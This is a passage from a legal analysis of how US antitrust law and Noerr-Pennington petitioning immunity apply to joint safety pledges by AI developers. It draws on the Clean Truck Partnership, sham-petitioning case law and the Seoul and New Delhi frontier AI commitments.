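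So one document contained the results of a petition, a regulator's promises, and two kinds of promise by competitors. The request for more time was plainly protected, but the promise to follow the rules was harder to classify. The promise not to sue was close to the silence that the smog decree had prohibited, except that the truck makers made it openly to a regulator as part of a bargain.

Nebraska and two fuel trade groups sued four truck makers and the trade association in a Nebraska state court on 19 November 2024. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, called the arrangement "a classic antitrust violation" in *Attorney General Hilgers Sues Truck Manufacturers for Conspiring to Force Transition*. He alleged the companies had conspired to make fewer diesel trucks for their own economic benefit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its own inquiry under section 5 of the FTC Act,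 which forbids unfair methods of competition. According to Proskauer's *FTC Focus When Green Goals and Antitrust Law Collide*, the companies' main defenses appeared to be Noerr-Pennington immunity and state-action immunity.

In June 2025 President Trump signed Congress's resolutions disapproving the waivers. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), filed on 11 August, ended the dispute with Nebraska and records that both sides considered the partnership void and that nobody admitted breaking the law. The FTC closed its inquiry on 12 August by a 3–0 vote, after the truck makers promised in writing to ignore the partnership's restrictions and never to enforce them against each other.

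The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) is the fullest official discussion of when a pledge to a regulator loses its protection. The four truck makers had about 99% of the American heavy-truck market, and their agreement included caps on sales of some products. The FTC gave three reasons for doubting that the immunities applied:

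- All the main competitors had signed a single document, so one of them might try to enforce its limits against another.
- The companies had promised to keep to the limits even if the board turned out to have no power to impose them. FTC staff called this the "Dead Hand Provision".
- California's voters and legislature had no obvious way to change the terms, which mattered mainly for state-action immunity.

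The second reason is the strongest. If a company promises its rivals and the regulator that it will obey a rule even after a court strikes it down, it can say that the government imposed the restraint only for the period when the rule was in force. The FTC thought the provision "complicates, and may well remove" any basis for either immunity.

The first reason is more speculative. The manufacturers stated that none of them had ever tried to enforce the agreement, which contained no penalties. The FTC answered that the mere possibility of enforcement could discourage a company from competing. This prediction may be correct, but the FTC never had to prove it. The agency was also defending the administration's policy on diesel trucks, so a court would read its statement as the argument of an interested enforcer. The FTC said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a violation.

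The truck makers had a reasonable reply about causation, though no court tested it. They told the Nebraska court that California law already required them to follow two of the main rules until 12 June 2025, so the partnership had changed nothing in the market. The strength of this reply depends on the rule. The EPA announced a waiver for California's electric-truck sales quotas in April 2023, before the partnership existed. It did not announce one for the limits on nitrogen oxides, a component of smog, until January 2025, although those limits began with model year 2024. The 2036 requirement had no waiver, so only the promise could have bound anyone to it.

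On 27 October 2025 California's air board sued the four truck makers for breach of contract and asked a state court to order them to carry out the partnership. Four days later, Judge Dena Coggins barred the board from enforcing the partnership while the truck makers' own federal lawsuit continued. She found "serious questions" about whether the Clean Air Act overrode the partnership, especially since the board was trying to enforce at least one standard that had no waiver. She did not rule on antitrust law or petitioning immunity, and she did not need to reach the truck makers' claim that the partnership violated their freedom of speech.

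That was a preliminary order. Both sides have since asked for a final judgment without trial, and the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* (2025) lists no decision on those requests. Its latest entry is a brief the state filed on 1 June 2026. A business group's separate suit against the partnership's signers moved from Illinois to a federal court in California in November 2025, according to Law360.

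The release rule is the part of the invented pledge most like the Dead Hand Provision, since Birch would have to follow it whatever Congress or the Commerce Department did. The signers of the September 2026 accord also took on their commitments without waiting for a law, but they promised controls and audits, and no reported term caps what they may sell. The Dead Hand Provision troubled the FTC because it kept a limit on output in force. A promise to keep hiring auditors after Congress rejects an auditing bill would raise much less concern.

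The lawsuit over the partnership is also a warning to companies that rely on the word "voluntary". The truck makers' agreement had no enforcement clause, yet the regulator sued them to enforce it. FTC Chairman Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that environmental and social goals "can never justify unlawful collusion", and he quoted *Trial Lawyers* in support. He was writing about trucks, but the same reasoning could apply to AI safety with little change.

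### Conduct without immunity can still be lawful

A company that can't use the immunity loses one defense, but many of its safety promises may still be lawful. Most agreements judged under the rule of reason survive. Under that test, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then show that it had competitive benefits, such as a better product or better-informed buyers. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm to competition.

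The promise by Alder, Birch and Cedar to test their models would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Each company would still choose its own products, prices and launch dates, and a common test would give buyers useful information. A promise to hire an outside auditor would add a cost but would not keep anyone from selling. The plaintiff would have a better case if the companies had agreed on the most they would pay auditors, because that would be price fixing among buyers.

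The plaintiff would also have a better case if the companies had agreed that none of them would test more thoroughly than the pledge required. The smog case is relevant because the carmakers were accused of suppressing competition over pollution control. AI developers likewise compete partly on safety, and a hospital may pay more for a model that resists misuse. An agreement that sets a maximum would protect companies that lag on safety from this competition, whereas a minimum would still let any company do better.

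Exchanging test results is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025. Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the companies used models already on the market, and suggests that worries about regulators may explain the choice. Results for a released model reveal little about a rival's plans, but results for an unreleased one may reveal how good it is and when it will be ready, which competitors normally keep from each other.

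Two statutes may also help with testing and information sharing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the participants have notified the government. Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover a joint test but not the release rule. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts some exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. That Act has an expiry date, so a company that wants to rely on it should check that it is still in force.

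A promise to limit output or releases faces the greatest antitrust risk. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could condemn a formal agreement to pause development under the per se rule. Even under the rule of reason, he warns, it might reject a safety defense, as the Supreme Court did in 1978 when engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public. He thinks a scheme in which each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

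The release rule has this weakness even though the companies adopted it for a good reason. Birch withheld a model that had passed, and the length of the delay depended on how quickly Alder could explain a failure. The drug company's lawyer would ask why Birch could not have run Alder's test on its own model, which might have taken only days. If Birch had no answer, the companies would have trouble justifying the rest of the eleven weeks under either legal test.

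### What a protected promise is worth

Legal protection for promising a delay can look worthless if companies risk triple damages for keeping the promise. An official who understood the law would give little in exchange for such a promise. The Third Circuit's tobacco decision avoids this problem by protecting much of what the companies did after they settled. Its reasoning has some appeal, because states do not drop lawsuits in return for promises alone.

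But most of AI companies' public promises do not need the immunity. A developer can hire an auditor, test a model or set up a board committee without restraining trade, so an official can give those promises full weight. The objection is strong only for promises to sell less or delay releases, and there the danger of protecting a cartel outweighs it.

Companies can still use the protected part of a pledge to seek permission for the rest. Alder, Birch and Cedar may jointly ask Congress to enact the release rule, or to exempt their cooperation as it exempted the steelmakers' cooperation in 1974.

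A dangerous model may be ready months before Congress can pass a law. Until then, each developer can decide on its own to hold back its model, but it may fear losing customers to a rival that releases one. This is a serious argument for a narrow antitrust exemption, and the companies are free to make it to Congress together. Persuading a court to grant the exemption under *Noerr* would be much harder, because the good results of the boycott in *Trial Lawyers* did not make it a petition.

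## When petitioning is a sham

A joint request to government loses its immunity if it is a sham, meaning that the companies are not really seeking government action and are using the petitioning process to hurt a competitor. Critics of AI companies often call any safety proposal a sham if it would profit the company making it. Courts have kept the exception much narrower, since most businesses that lobby hope to benefit.

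The sham exception matters only for conduct that would otherwise be immune. If AI developers privately promise one another to delay their models, they are not petitioning the government, and a customer who sues over the delay does not have to prove a sham. The subscribers are in this position. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to "private self-serving agreements" between the companies, Huamani reported.

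### From publicity campaigns to lawsuits

The sham exception began as a remark in *Noerr*. Justice Black wrote that a publicity campaign apparently aimed at government might be "a mere sham" hiding a direct attack on a rival's dealings with its customers. The railroads' campaign was not a sham, because they really wanted the truck bill vetoed and succeeded.

*California Motor Transport* was the first clear example of sham petitioning. The highway carriers had allegedly opposed nearly all their competitors' license applications, regardless of merit. An opposed applicant has to pay lawyers and wait, even if the agency eventually grants the license. In *Enforcement Perspectives on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* (2006), the FTC cites abuse of government processes as an example of "cheap exclusion", which means shutting out rivals in a way that costs little relative to the potential gain.

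The Supreme Court's *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991) explains what separates sham petitioning from ordinary lobbying. Columbia Outdoor Advertising controlled more than 95% of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina. The mayor and other council members were friends of its majority owner, and the company sometimes gave their campaigns money and free billboard space. When a competitor called Omni began putting up billboards in 1981, Columbia Outdoor's executives asked city officials to restrict billboard construction. The council first required its own approval for new billboards, but a state court struck that ordinance down. In September 1982 the council passed another that limited the size, location and spacing of billboards. Columbia Outdoor already had its billboards in place, so the limits mostly hurt Omni.

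A jury awarded Omni $1 million before trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside, the appeals court restored it, and the Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a sham means using "the governmental process—as opposed to the outcome of that process" as a weapon against competition. His standard example was a company that files frivolous objections to a rival's license, expecting to lose, to impose expense and delay. Columbia Outdoor had tried to hurt Omni through the ordinance itself, and Scalia wrote that its lobbying was "if anything more in earnest than it should have been".

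Omni also complained that officials had never seriously considered its side. Scalia answered that every lobbyist tries to get officials to ignore his opponents, and that the Sherman Act does not regulate such tactics when the lobbyist really wants the government to act. He also rejected a separate exception for companies that conspire with officials, because officials often agree to do what citizens ask and should be able to. An AI company's friendship with the White House therefore would not by itself remove the immunity.

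Omni had also accused Columbia Outdoor of spreading false rumors, charging artificially low prices and trying to get customers to break their contracts. The Court left open a new trial on those private acts if the evidence was sufficient and Omni had preserved the claim.

Two years later the Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993) set out a test for sham lawsuits. A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented movies on videodisc for guests to watch in their rooms. Eight film studios sued it for copyright infringement and lost. The hotel then argued that the suit was a sham because the studios never honestly believed they had a good claim.

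Justice Clarence Thomas answered with a test in two steps:

1. The lawsuit must be objectively baseless, so that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits".
2. If it is, the court then looks at motive, to see whether the suit concealed an attempt to interfere directly with a competitor through the process of suing.

The hotel failed at the first step, so the studios' motives were irrelevant. The law on videodisc rentals was unsettled in 1986, and the studios might have won in two other federal circuits. Thomas added that a winning lawsuit is never a sham and that a losing one is not necessarily a sham. A plaintiff who proves both steps removes the immunity but must still prove an antitrust violation.

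Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the first step was too generous. A company with some chance of winning might still sue only because the litigation would damage a competitor. A large AI developer might spend $2 million pursuing a start-up over a $10,000 copyright claim, hoping to scare off the start-up's investors. If the claim is reasonable, Thomas's test protects the suit even if the developer doesn't care about the $10,000, whereas Stevens would have left open the possibility that the suit was a sham.

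### Why the test does not suit lobbying

A judge can decide whether a lawsuit is baseless because the law specifies what a plaintiff must prove to win. There is no comparable standard for legislative proposals. Congress can pass a bill because the evidence supports it, because voters want it, or as a political favor. A proposal with almost no chance of passing may still be sincere, since people often propose bills years before they expect a vote.

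The question about motive is easier to apply to lobbying, because a court can ask whether the companies wanted the law or only the trouble that lobbying for it would cause. But without a baselessness requirement to screen out weak cases first, almost any lobbying campaign could lead to a trial about motive, which *Noerr* was supposed to prevent.

The Ninth Circuit has tried to adapt the exception to the kind of government body being petitioned. Muris's opinion for the FTC in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2004) draws heavily on that court's *Kottle v. Northwest Kidney Centers* (1998). *Kottle* describes the exception as "extraordinarily narrow" for legislatures. Executive bodies vary too much for a single rule. Asking whether a petition was baseless makes little sense when an agency may decide as it likes, but if enforceable standards limit what the agency may decide,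 a court can treat it somewhat like another court and ask that question.

*Kottle* also recognizes three kinds of sham in litigation: a baseless lawsuit, a series of suits filed without regard to their merits, and deliberate misrepresentation that deprives the case of its legitimacy. The Ninth Circuit has not relaxed the requirements for plaintiffs since then. Mulligan and Richardson's *9th Circuit reaffirms expansive First Amendment petition rights in real estate lawsuit* describes a later decision, *Relevant Group v. Nourmand*, in which the court reiterated that plaintiffs must show objective baselessness.

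These rules make it hard to call a White House pledge a sham. The President has wide discretion over whether to propose a law, and nobody can say that a request for one fails on the merits. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the pledge was not a petition.

### Lies to politicians and lies to agencies

Companies that lie to the government usually want it to act on the lie, so Scalia's distinction between process and outcome tends to protect them. The FTC confronted this difficulty in its case against the oil company Unocal. According to the FTC's complaint, Unocal gave the California Air Resources Board research on how gasoline's composition affects pollution. In August 1991 Unocal told the board that the data were "non-proprietary", but did not say that it had already applied for a patent on gasoline with some of the same properties.

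In November 1991, the board adopted gasoline rules that covered eight properties, five of which appeared in Unocal's patent application. Unocal then amended the application to match the rules more closely. It announced the patent in January 1995, after refiners had spent billions of dollars adapting their plants. A jury later awarded Unocal 5.75 cents a gallon on infringing gasoline.

An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the complaint, largely because he thought the immunity covered Unocal's dealings with the board. The commissioners reinstated the complaint in July 2004 by a 5–0 vote. They had to assume the allegations were true, and the FTC said at the time that no trial had tested them.

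Muris, then the FTC's chairman, reasoned that false petitioning can lose its protection outside politics. Four features of a proceeding help to show whether it is political:

- whether officials expect the truth or expect the exaggeration common in politics;
- how much freedom the law gives them in deciding;
- how far they must rely on facts that only the petitioner has;
- whether a court can tell that the falsehood caused the decision.

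The falsehood must also be deliberate, possible to check, and central to the proceeding. A fabricated test result might qualify, but an honest mistake about a model's abilities or a sweeping prediction that AI will endanger humanity would not.

Muris also cited a Supreme Court decision holding that the Constitution does not protect intentional and reckless falsehoods in a petition to the President. But that case was about libel, and Noerr-Pennington immunity also rests on the Sherman Act, which *Noerr* held did not reach deception in a political campaign. An executive who lies to the President about safety could therefore lose the First Amendment defense and still have the statutory one.

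Muris's approach calls for caution. In *Omni*, the Supreme Court warned judges against probing official decisions to find out what had influenced them. In 1999 the FTC itself, joining a Justice Department brief, doubted whether a few valid claims about misrepresentation would justify the cost of litigating many bad ones. Muris acknowledged the brief but thought the concern weaker where a deceived agency had rules to follow and a record of the evidence. He had the better argument for a proceeding like the one he described, since an agency that depends on a company's data can't easily protect itself from false data.

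No court ruled on whether he was right about Unocal. The company settled in 2005, while Chevron was buying it, and stopped collecting royalties on the patents. The FTC acknowledged that the case could have taken years and that the agency might have lost.

Most appeals courts that had considered the question before 2004 accepted that misrepresentation could defeat the immunity in some settings. The Third Circuit is the main exception. In its *In re: Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation* (2024), vaccine buyers alleged that Merck's false labeling kept competing vaccines off the market for several years, because rival makers could not show that their vaccines worked as well as Merck's. According to the American Antitrust Institute, the court treated the label's statements as protected petitioning even if Merck knew they were false when it made them. The ruling is non-precedential, so it does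 not bind later panels of the court. In February 2025 the Third Circuit declined to rehear the case, although three judges voted to rehear it.

The buyers then asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Chatom Primary Care asked whether a company that deliberately deceives the government in an adjudication becomes immune because the deception succeeds. Merck opposed review. In its *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari* (2025), Chatom argued that even Merck did not dispute that the circuits disagree and that the Third Circuit is alone in its view. The Court expressly left the question open in 1993, so anyone relying on either view should check what it did with the petition.

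The disagreement could matter for AI companies like Alder, Birch and Cedar, the hypothetical developers with a joint pledge. Suppose Congress orders a federal testing office to choose a compulsory safety test based on written evidence. The three companies submit fabricated results showing that a $50,000 test misses serious dangers, so the office requires one that costs $3 million. Their smaller competitor, Dogwood, can't afford it and loses a year of sales.

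Under Muris's approach, Dogwood has a good argument against immunity. The office relied on specific factual claims that the companies knew were false, and the written record may show that those claims determined the result. The Third Circuit would probably protect the companies, because they wanted the rule the office adopted. In the Ninth Circuit, Dogwood would cite *Kottle*, and the companies would cite *Sessions*, in which the same court refused to investigate whether a manufacturer's lies had influenced fire officials. Dogwood could reply that those officials had no formal record comparable to the testing office's. If the companies had instead told the same lie to senators debating the bill, they would almost certainly be immune everywhere.

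### The charge that they want rules to burden smaller rivals

Critics of AI companies' safety proposals usually complain that rules protect the businesses already at the top, and they call such a rule a moat. A $20 million annual license would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but it could use up everything a start-up had raised.

Seeking a licensing law is not a sham, even if the companies want it only because it would protect them from competitors. Columbia Outdoor sought an ordinance that hurt a newcomer and spared its own billboards, and it was immune because the harm came from the ordinance. Critics' evidence that the companies would profit from the license helps the companies here, because it makes it harder to argue that they don't really want it.

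The companies can also answer the charge of self-interest. Rules for the most capable models would apply first to the companies that build them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, could point out that he has publicly welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", which would bind his own company. A danger can also be real even if the person warning about it stands to gain, and people with no financial stake may want the same rules, just as residents and newspaper writers in Columbia also wanted fewer billboards.

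None of this proves that the companies acted in good faith. A single federal framework might also spare the largest companies from stricter state laws, and a company can accept an expensive rule because it will burden competitors more. Congress can address that by exempting small developers or considering who would pay. A court deciding on immunity does not need to determine the companies' motives.

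The companies could lose their immunity if they used an existing licensing process without wanting any decision from it. Suppose each objection to a license automatically stops the clock for 60 days, and the five largest developers take turns filing objections they know are worthless. Five objections filed one after another would keep a start-up's model off the market for 300 days, even if the agency rejected all of them. This conduct closely resembles that in *California Motor Transport*, and the start-up would have a strong case that the objections were a sham.

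### The charge that they pledge only to delay legislation

A company might sign a voluntary pledge mainly so that senators will say the problem is under control and put off a bill. That is probably not a sham either, because the company wants a government decision, namely the postponement of the bill.

Scalia wrote in *Omni* that lobbying meant to delay a competitor is a sham only if the lobbyist expects the delay to come from the lobbying itself and not from what the government does as a result. Delaying a bill doesn't usually stop competitors from selling anything. If Congress waits a year to regulate AI, a start-up can keep selling its models without a license for that year. People who wanted the law's protection may be worse off, but the companies have not used the legislative process to obstruct a rival's business.

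The best authority for the other side is *Litton Systems v. AT&T* (1983), which Muris discusses. Federal regulators were considering standards for connecting other companies' equipment to the telephone network. AT&T made unsupported claims that the equipment would damage the network and pretended to cooperate with an advisory committee. The Second Circuit held that much of this was not petitioning. It held in the alternative that AT&T's conduct was a sham because AT&T hoped to delay the government's decision rather than influence it.

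A plaintiff could compare a hollow AI pledge with AT&T's feigned cooperation, but AT&T was opposing a standard that would have helped its competitors connect their equipment, so it gained from every month without a decision. The comparison would be closer if a start-up needed a new federal rule before it could sell to hospitals, and the large developers joined the drafting committee just to keep the committee from finishing. *Omni* is more relevant to a pledge that merely makes Congress less eager to legislate, and it is also the later and more authoritative decision.

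### The charge that they never meant to comply

Suppose six companies promise the President that outside auditors will examine their models, but none intends to hire one. They hope he will drop a plan for compulsory audits, and he does. The promise is a lie, but it is probably not a sham under *Noerr*, because the companies wanted the President to act on it and he did.

The misrepresentation cases would not help a plaintiff much here. Muris did treat Unocal's alleged deceit about its patent plans as a possible ground for liability, so a false promise about the future is not automatically safe. But the President can abandon a policy for any reason and keeps no formal record of evidence that a court could examine, so the plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that this promise changed his mind. A false promise made to a licensing agency to obtain a particular license would be more dangerous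 for the companies.

They have more reason to worry about consumer law. Besides unfair methods of competition, section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive acts or practices. The FTC generally has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Even a company that intended to hire an auditor could therefore be liable if it never did and kept advertising its models as audited.

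The FTC has treated a broken commitment to a voluntary framework as deception before. In 2011 it charged Google over its social network Buzz, partly for falsely claiming to follow the Safe Harbor privacy principles, which American companies could choose to adopt under an arrangement with the European Union. Google settled the charges.

The wording of an AI pledge would matter a great deal in such a case. An investigator can easily find out whether a company hired an outside auditor or set up a board committee, but would find it much harder to show that its controls were not "robust". The audience matters too, because a claim made to the President over lunch may never reach customers, while the same claim on a page selling subscriptions plainly does.

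The companies might raise Noerr-Pennington immunity in a consumer case, since courts have applied it to more than antitrust claims. It should not protect the subscription page, because selling to customers is not petitioning, even if the page repeats a sentence from a White House document. A claim that the statement to the President was itself deceptive would be harder to bring.

If the FTC won, it could order the company to stop making the claim, and it could seek civil penalties if the company broke the order. Customers can't sue under section 5, but many states have consumer protection laws that let them sue. A subscriber would usually have to show a loss, for example by proving that she paid more for one chatbot than for a cheaper alternative because of the promised audits.

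Antitrust law would be a poor way to pursue the same complaint, especially if a company broke a promise to delay a model. If it secretly ignored the promise and released the model on its original schedule, it would have misled people who relied on its word, but its customers would not have been harmed by any delay.

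## Pledges made to foreign governments and at international summits

AI developers made one of their strictest joint promises at a summit in Seoul, hosted by Britain and South Korea. If an American customer sued over such a promise, the companies might argue that they had been petitioning foreign governments. US courts have disagreed about whether Noerr-Pennington immunity covers petitions abroad, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The disagreement matters only for real requests, because a promise that would not count as a petition if made in Washington would not count as one if made in Seoul.

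### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) name 16 original signers. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. All 16 agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text has eight numbered commitments, under which the signers will:

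1. assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate";
3. explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds;
4. decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
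6. assign people and resources to the work;
7. report publicly on their progress, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information;
8. explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

The fourth commitment matters most for antitrust. In the extreme case, the signers promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise limits output, and the reported terms of the September 2026 accord include no such limit.

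This limit is fairly safe legally, however, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. No company has to wait for a competitor's test results, as the hypothetical developer Birch did when it withheld a model that had passed. The signers may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. A plaintiff would have to show that a company held back a model because of the shared promise rather than its own view of the danger. The companies would face more legal risk if they later met and agreed on a common threshold.

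The commitments do not ask any government to act. They mention governments as advisers and as recipients of information. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says that the two host governments "secured commitment" from the companies. The closest thing to a request is a comment at the end of the release by Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who wrote that the commitments help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". He did not say which country should regulate or how, and the other signers did not adopt his words.

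### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Britain convened the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Four major developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The article also cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Governments, for their part, would build their own testing capacity and might later develop shared standards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

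A company that lets officials test its model is cooperating with a government, but it is not asking the government for anything. The companies would also struggle to show that they were trying to prevent a British law. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to companies' safety policies, tells readers not to treat it as "government policy that must be enacted".

The frameworks promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's best-known result was a declaration by governments, and no comparable joint safety pledge by the developers is known. Four more companies have joined the original 16 Seoul signers, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. The missing frameworks embarrass the signers but would help them in an antitrust case, because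 they suggest that each company decided for itself what the pledge required.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists the companies behind the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the Indian government announced the commitments and the companies endorsed them. The companies agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated data on how people use AI before the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027. They also agreed to improve their tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures.

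India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the data would support "evidence-based policy making on jobs, skills and economic transformation", according to Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’*. The Court in *Noerr* valued lobbying partly because businesses give officials facts they would otherwise lack, so the companies' promise to publish the data partly resembles a petition. But they will publish it for everyone and have not said what they want officials to do with it. They may not need the immunity, because publishing aggregated usage figures does not delay any product. Figures detailed enough to reveal each company's sales, however, would raise the usual concerns about competitors exchanging information.

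### Two oil disputes

The American cases on foreign petitioning involve much clearer requests than these. In 1969 Occidental Petroleum obtained an offshore oil concession from the ruler of Umm al Qaywayn, a small sheikdom on the Persian Gulf. Buttes Gas & Oil and a partner obtained one from neighboring Sharjah. Tests then showed extensive oil nine miles off an island that Sharjah claimed, in waters that Occidental considered part of its own concession.

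Occidental alleged that Buttes and its partner prepared decrees for Sharjah's ruler that extended his waters from three miles to twelve, and that one of the decrees was backdated. It said they also persuaded Iran's national oil company to claim the island for Iran, and persuaded the British Foreign Office to ask Occidental to delay drilling until the rival claims were resolved. In June 1970 members of the Royal Navy boarded Occidental's equipment, and two days later the ruler of Umm al Qaywayn told the company not to drill in the disputed area. Occidental sued for three times the $100 million it thought the oil was worth.

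In *Occidental Petroleum Corp. v. Buttes Gas & Oil Co.* (C.D. Cal. 1971), Judge Harry Pregerson refused to apply *Noerr* because neither of its grounds fitted dealings with a foreign ruler. He found that the First Amendment right to petition "the Government" has little or no application to foreign governments. In *Noerr*, the Supreme Court had also interpreted the Sherman Act in light of representative democracy, where lawmakers need to hear from the people they represent, and Pregerson thought the alleged dealings in the Gulf were "a far cry" from that.

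Occidental still lost because of the act of state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge the validity of a foreign government's official acts in its own territory. Occidental could not prove its case without challenging Sharjah's decree and Iran's claim. The Ninth Circuit affirmed on that ground in 1972 and did not rule on the immunity. Pregerson's view of *Noerr* is therefore one trial judge's opinion on a point that did not decide the case.

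The other dispute began when Libya nationalized British Petroleum's half of an oil concession in 1971 and the half belonging to the Hunt brothers of Texas in 1973. Coastal States, an American company, was buying the oil from Libya's state company. The Hunts joined British Petroleum in 21 lawsuits around the world to claim ownership of the oil, and warned hundreds of possible buyers that they would sue. Coastal said the campaign frightened off its customers and bankers and amounted to a boycott under Section 1.

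In *Coastal States Marketing, Inc. v. Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1983), the Fifth Circuit held that the Hunts were immune, including for their lawsuits in foreign courts. Judge Alvin Rubin wrote that *Noerr* had interpreted the Sherman Act and was not a First Amendment decision. He saw no reason for an American court to treat petitioning abroad as evidence of a violation if the Act does not penalize the same conduct at home. He also refused to make the immunity depend on the political character of the foreign government.

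Rubin read *Noerr*'s holding correctly but discussed the reasons for it only briefly. Pregerson was right that one of those reasons, the link between American voters and their representatives, does not apply in Libya or Sharjah. *Noerr*'s other statutory reason, that the Sherman Act does not reach restraints resulting from valid government action, applies more readily abroad. A Korean licensing law, like a Pennsylvania truck law, is not a private agreement. On that reasoning, companies can jointly ask Korea for the law without violating the Act. But their protection would rest on the statute alone, so Congress could remove it.

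Both judges discussed the Supreme Court's *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962). During the Second World War, Canada had made a Union Carbide subsidiary its exclusive agent for buying vanadium, a metal used in steel, and the subsidiary allegedly used that position to shut out a competitor. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Noerr* because the subsidiary was doing private business and was not seeking any law. Rubin inferred that *Noerr* would have applied if the subsidiary had actually lobbied Canada. Pregerson, whose reading is more cautious, thought it equally likely that the Court had not needed to decide that question. The decision is more useful as a warning to AI developers. If a foreign government let a group of them choose which models its hospitals could buy, their choices would look more like the subsidiary's purchasing than like petitioning.

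Later courts have mostly followed the Fifth Circuit but have added little reasoning. *Recent Cases on Antitrust Implications of Petitioning Foreign Governments* (Asciolla, 2011) cites decisions from federal trial courts in Virginia, New Jersey and California that applied the immunity to petitions to foreign governments. In one of them, *Luxpro v. Apple* (2011), a California judge held that the immunity covered Apple's requests for court orders in Germany and Taiwan against a maker of music players.

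In a second California case that year, airlines had collectively sought foreign governments' approval for a fuel surcharge. Passengers sued, and the judge agreed with them that filing rates together was not a petition. The passengers did not dispute that the immunity could apply abroad. Asciolla, who represents plaintiffs, saw a "modest trend" toward immunity but advised companies not to take much comfort from it. The trend needs to be checked against newer decisions, especially from the Ninth Circuit, which would bind the court hearing the subscribers' suit.

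### The enforcers' position

The Justice Department and the FTC have taken a more definite position than the courts. In their joint *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017), which replaced a 1995 edition and appear to be current, the agencies state that they will not challenge "genuine efforts to obtain or influence action by foreign government entities". They make exceptions for shams and for cases in which the immunity would not apply in the United States, and they cite *Allied Tube* as an example.

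The guidelines describe a mining company that asks a foreign ministry to close a competitor's mine for safety reasons. The ministry investigates, and the mine shuts temporarily. The agencies would not act against the company for its complaint, even though success would give it an effective monopoly in the United States. But this policy covers only which cases the agencies will bring and does not stop a customer from suing.

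In an example closer to an AI summit, officials from three countries (Alpha, Beta and Gamma) urge their producers of a commodity to cut output together. Gamma then orders the cuts and threatens substantial penalties, while the producers in Alpha and Beta agree among themselves to make similar ones. The Department of Justice would recognize a defense, foreign sovereign compulsion, only for Gamma's producers. The defense requires a government order backed by severe penalties, and it generally covers only what a company can do entirely within that government's territory. If ministers at a summit encourage developers to slow down without ordering it, the developers are in the same position as the producers in Alpha and Beta.

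A host government's wishes may still persuade enforcers not to challenge a pledge, because they consider comity, the respect governments give to one another's laws and interests, before suing. Some courts also consider comity in private suits.

### When American law reaches a pledge made abroad

Companies cannot avoid the Sherman Act by signing an agreement in another country. If American developers agree in Seoul to delay a product in the United States, they restrain American commerce just as they would by agreeing in San Francisco.

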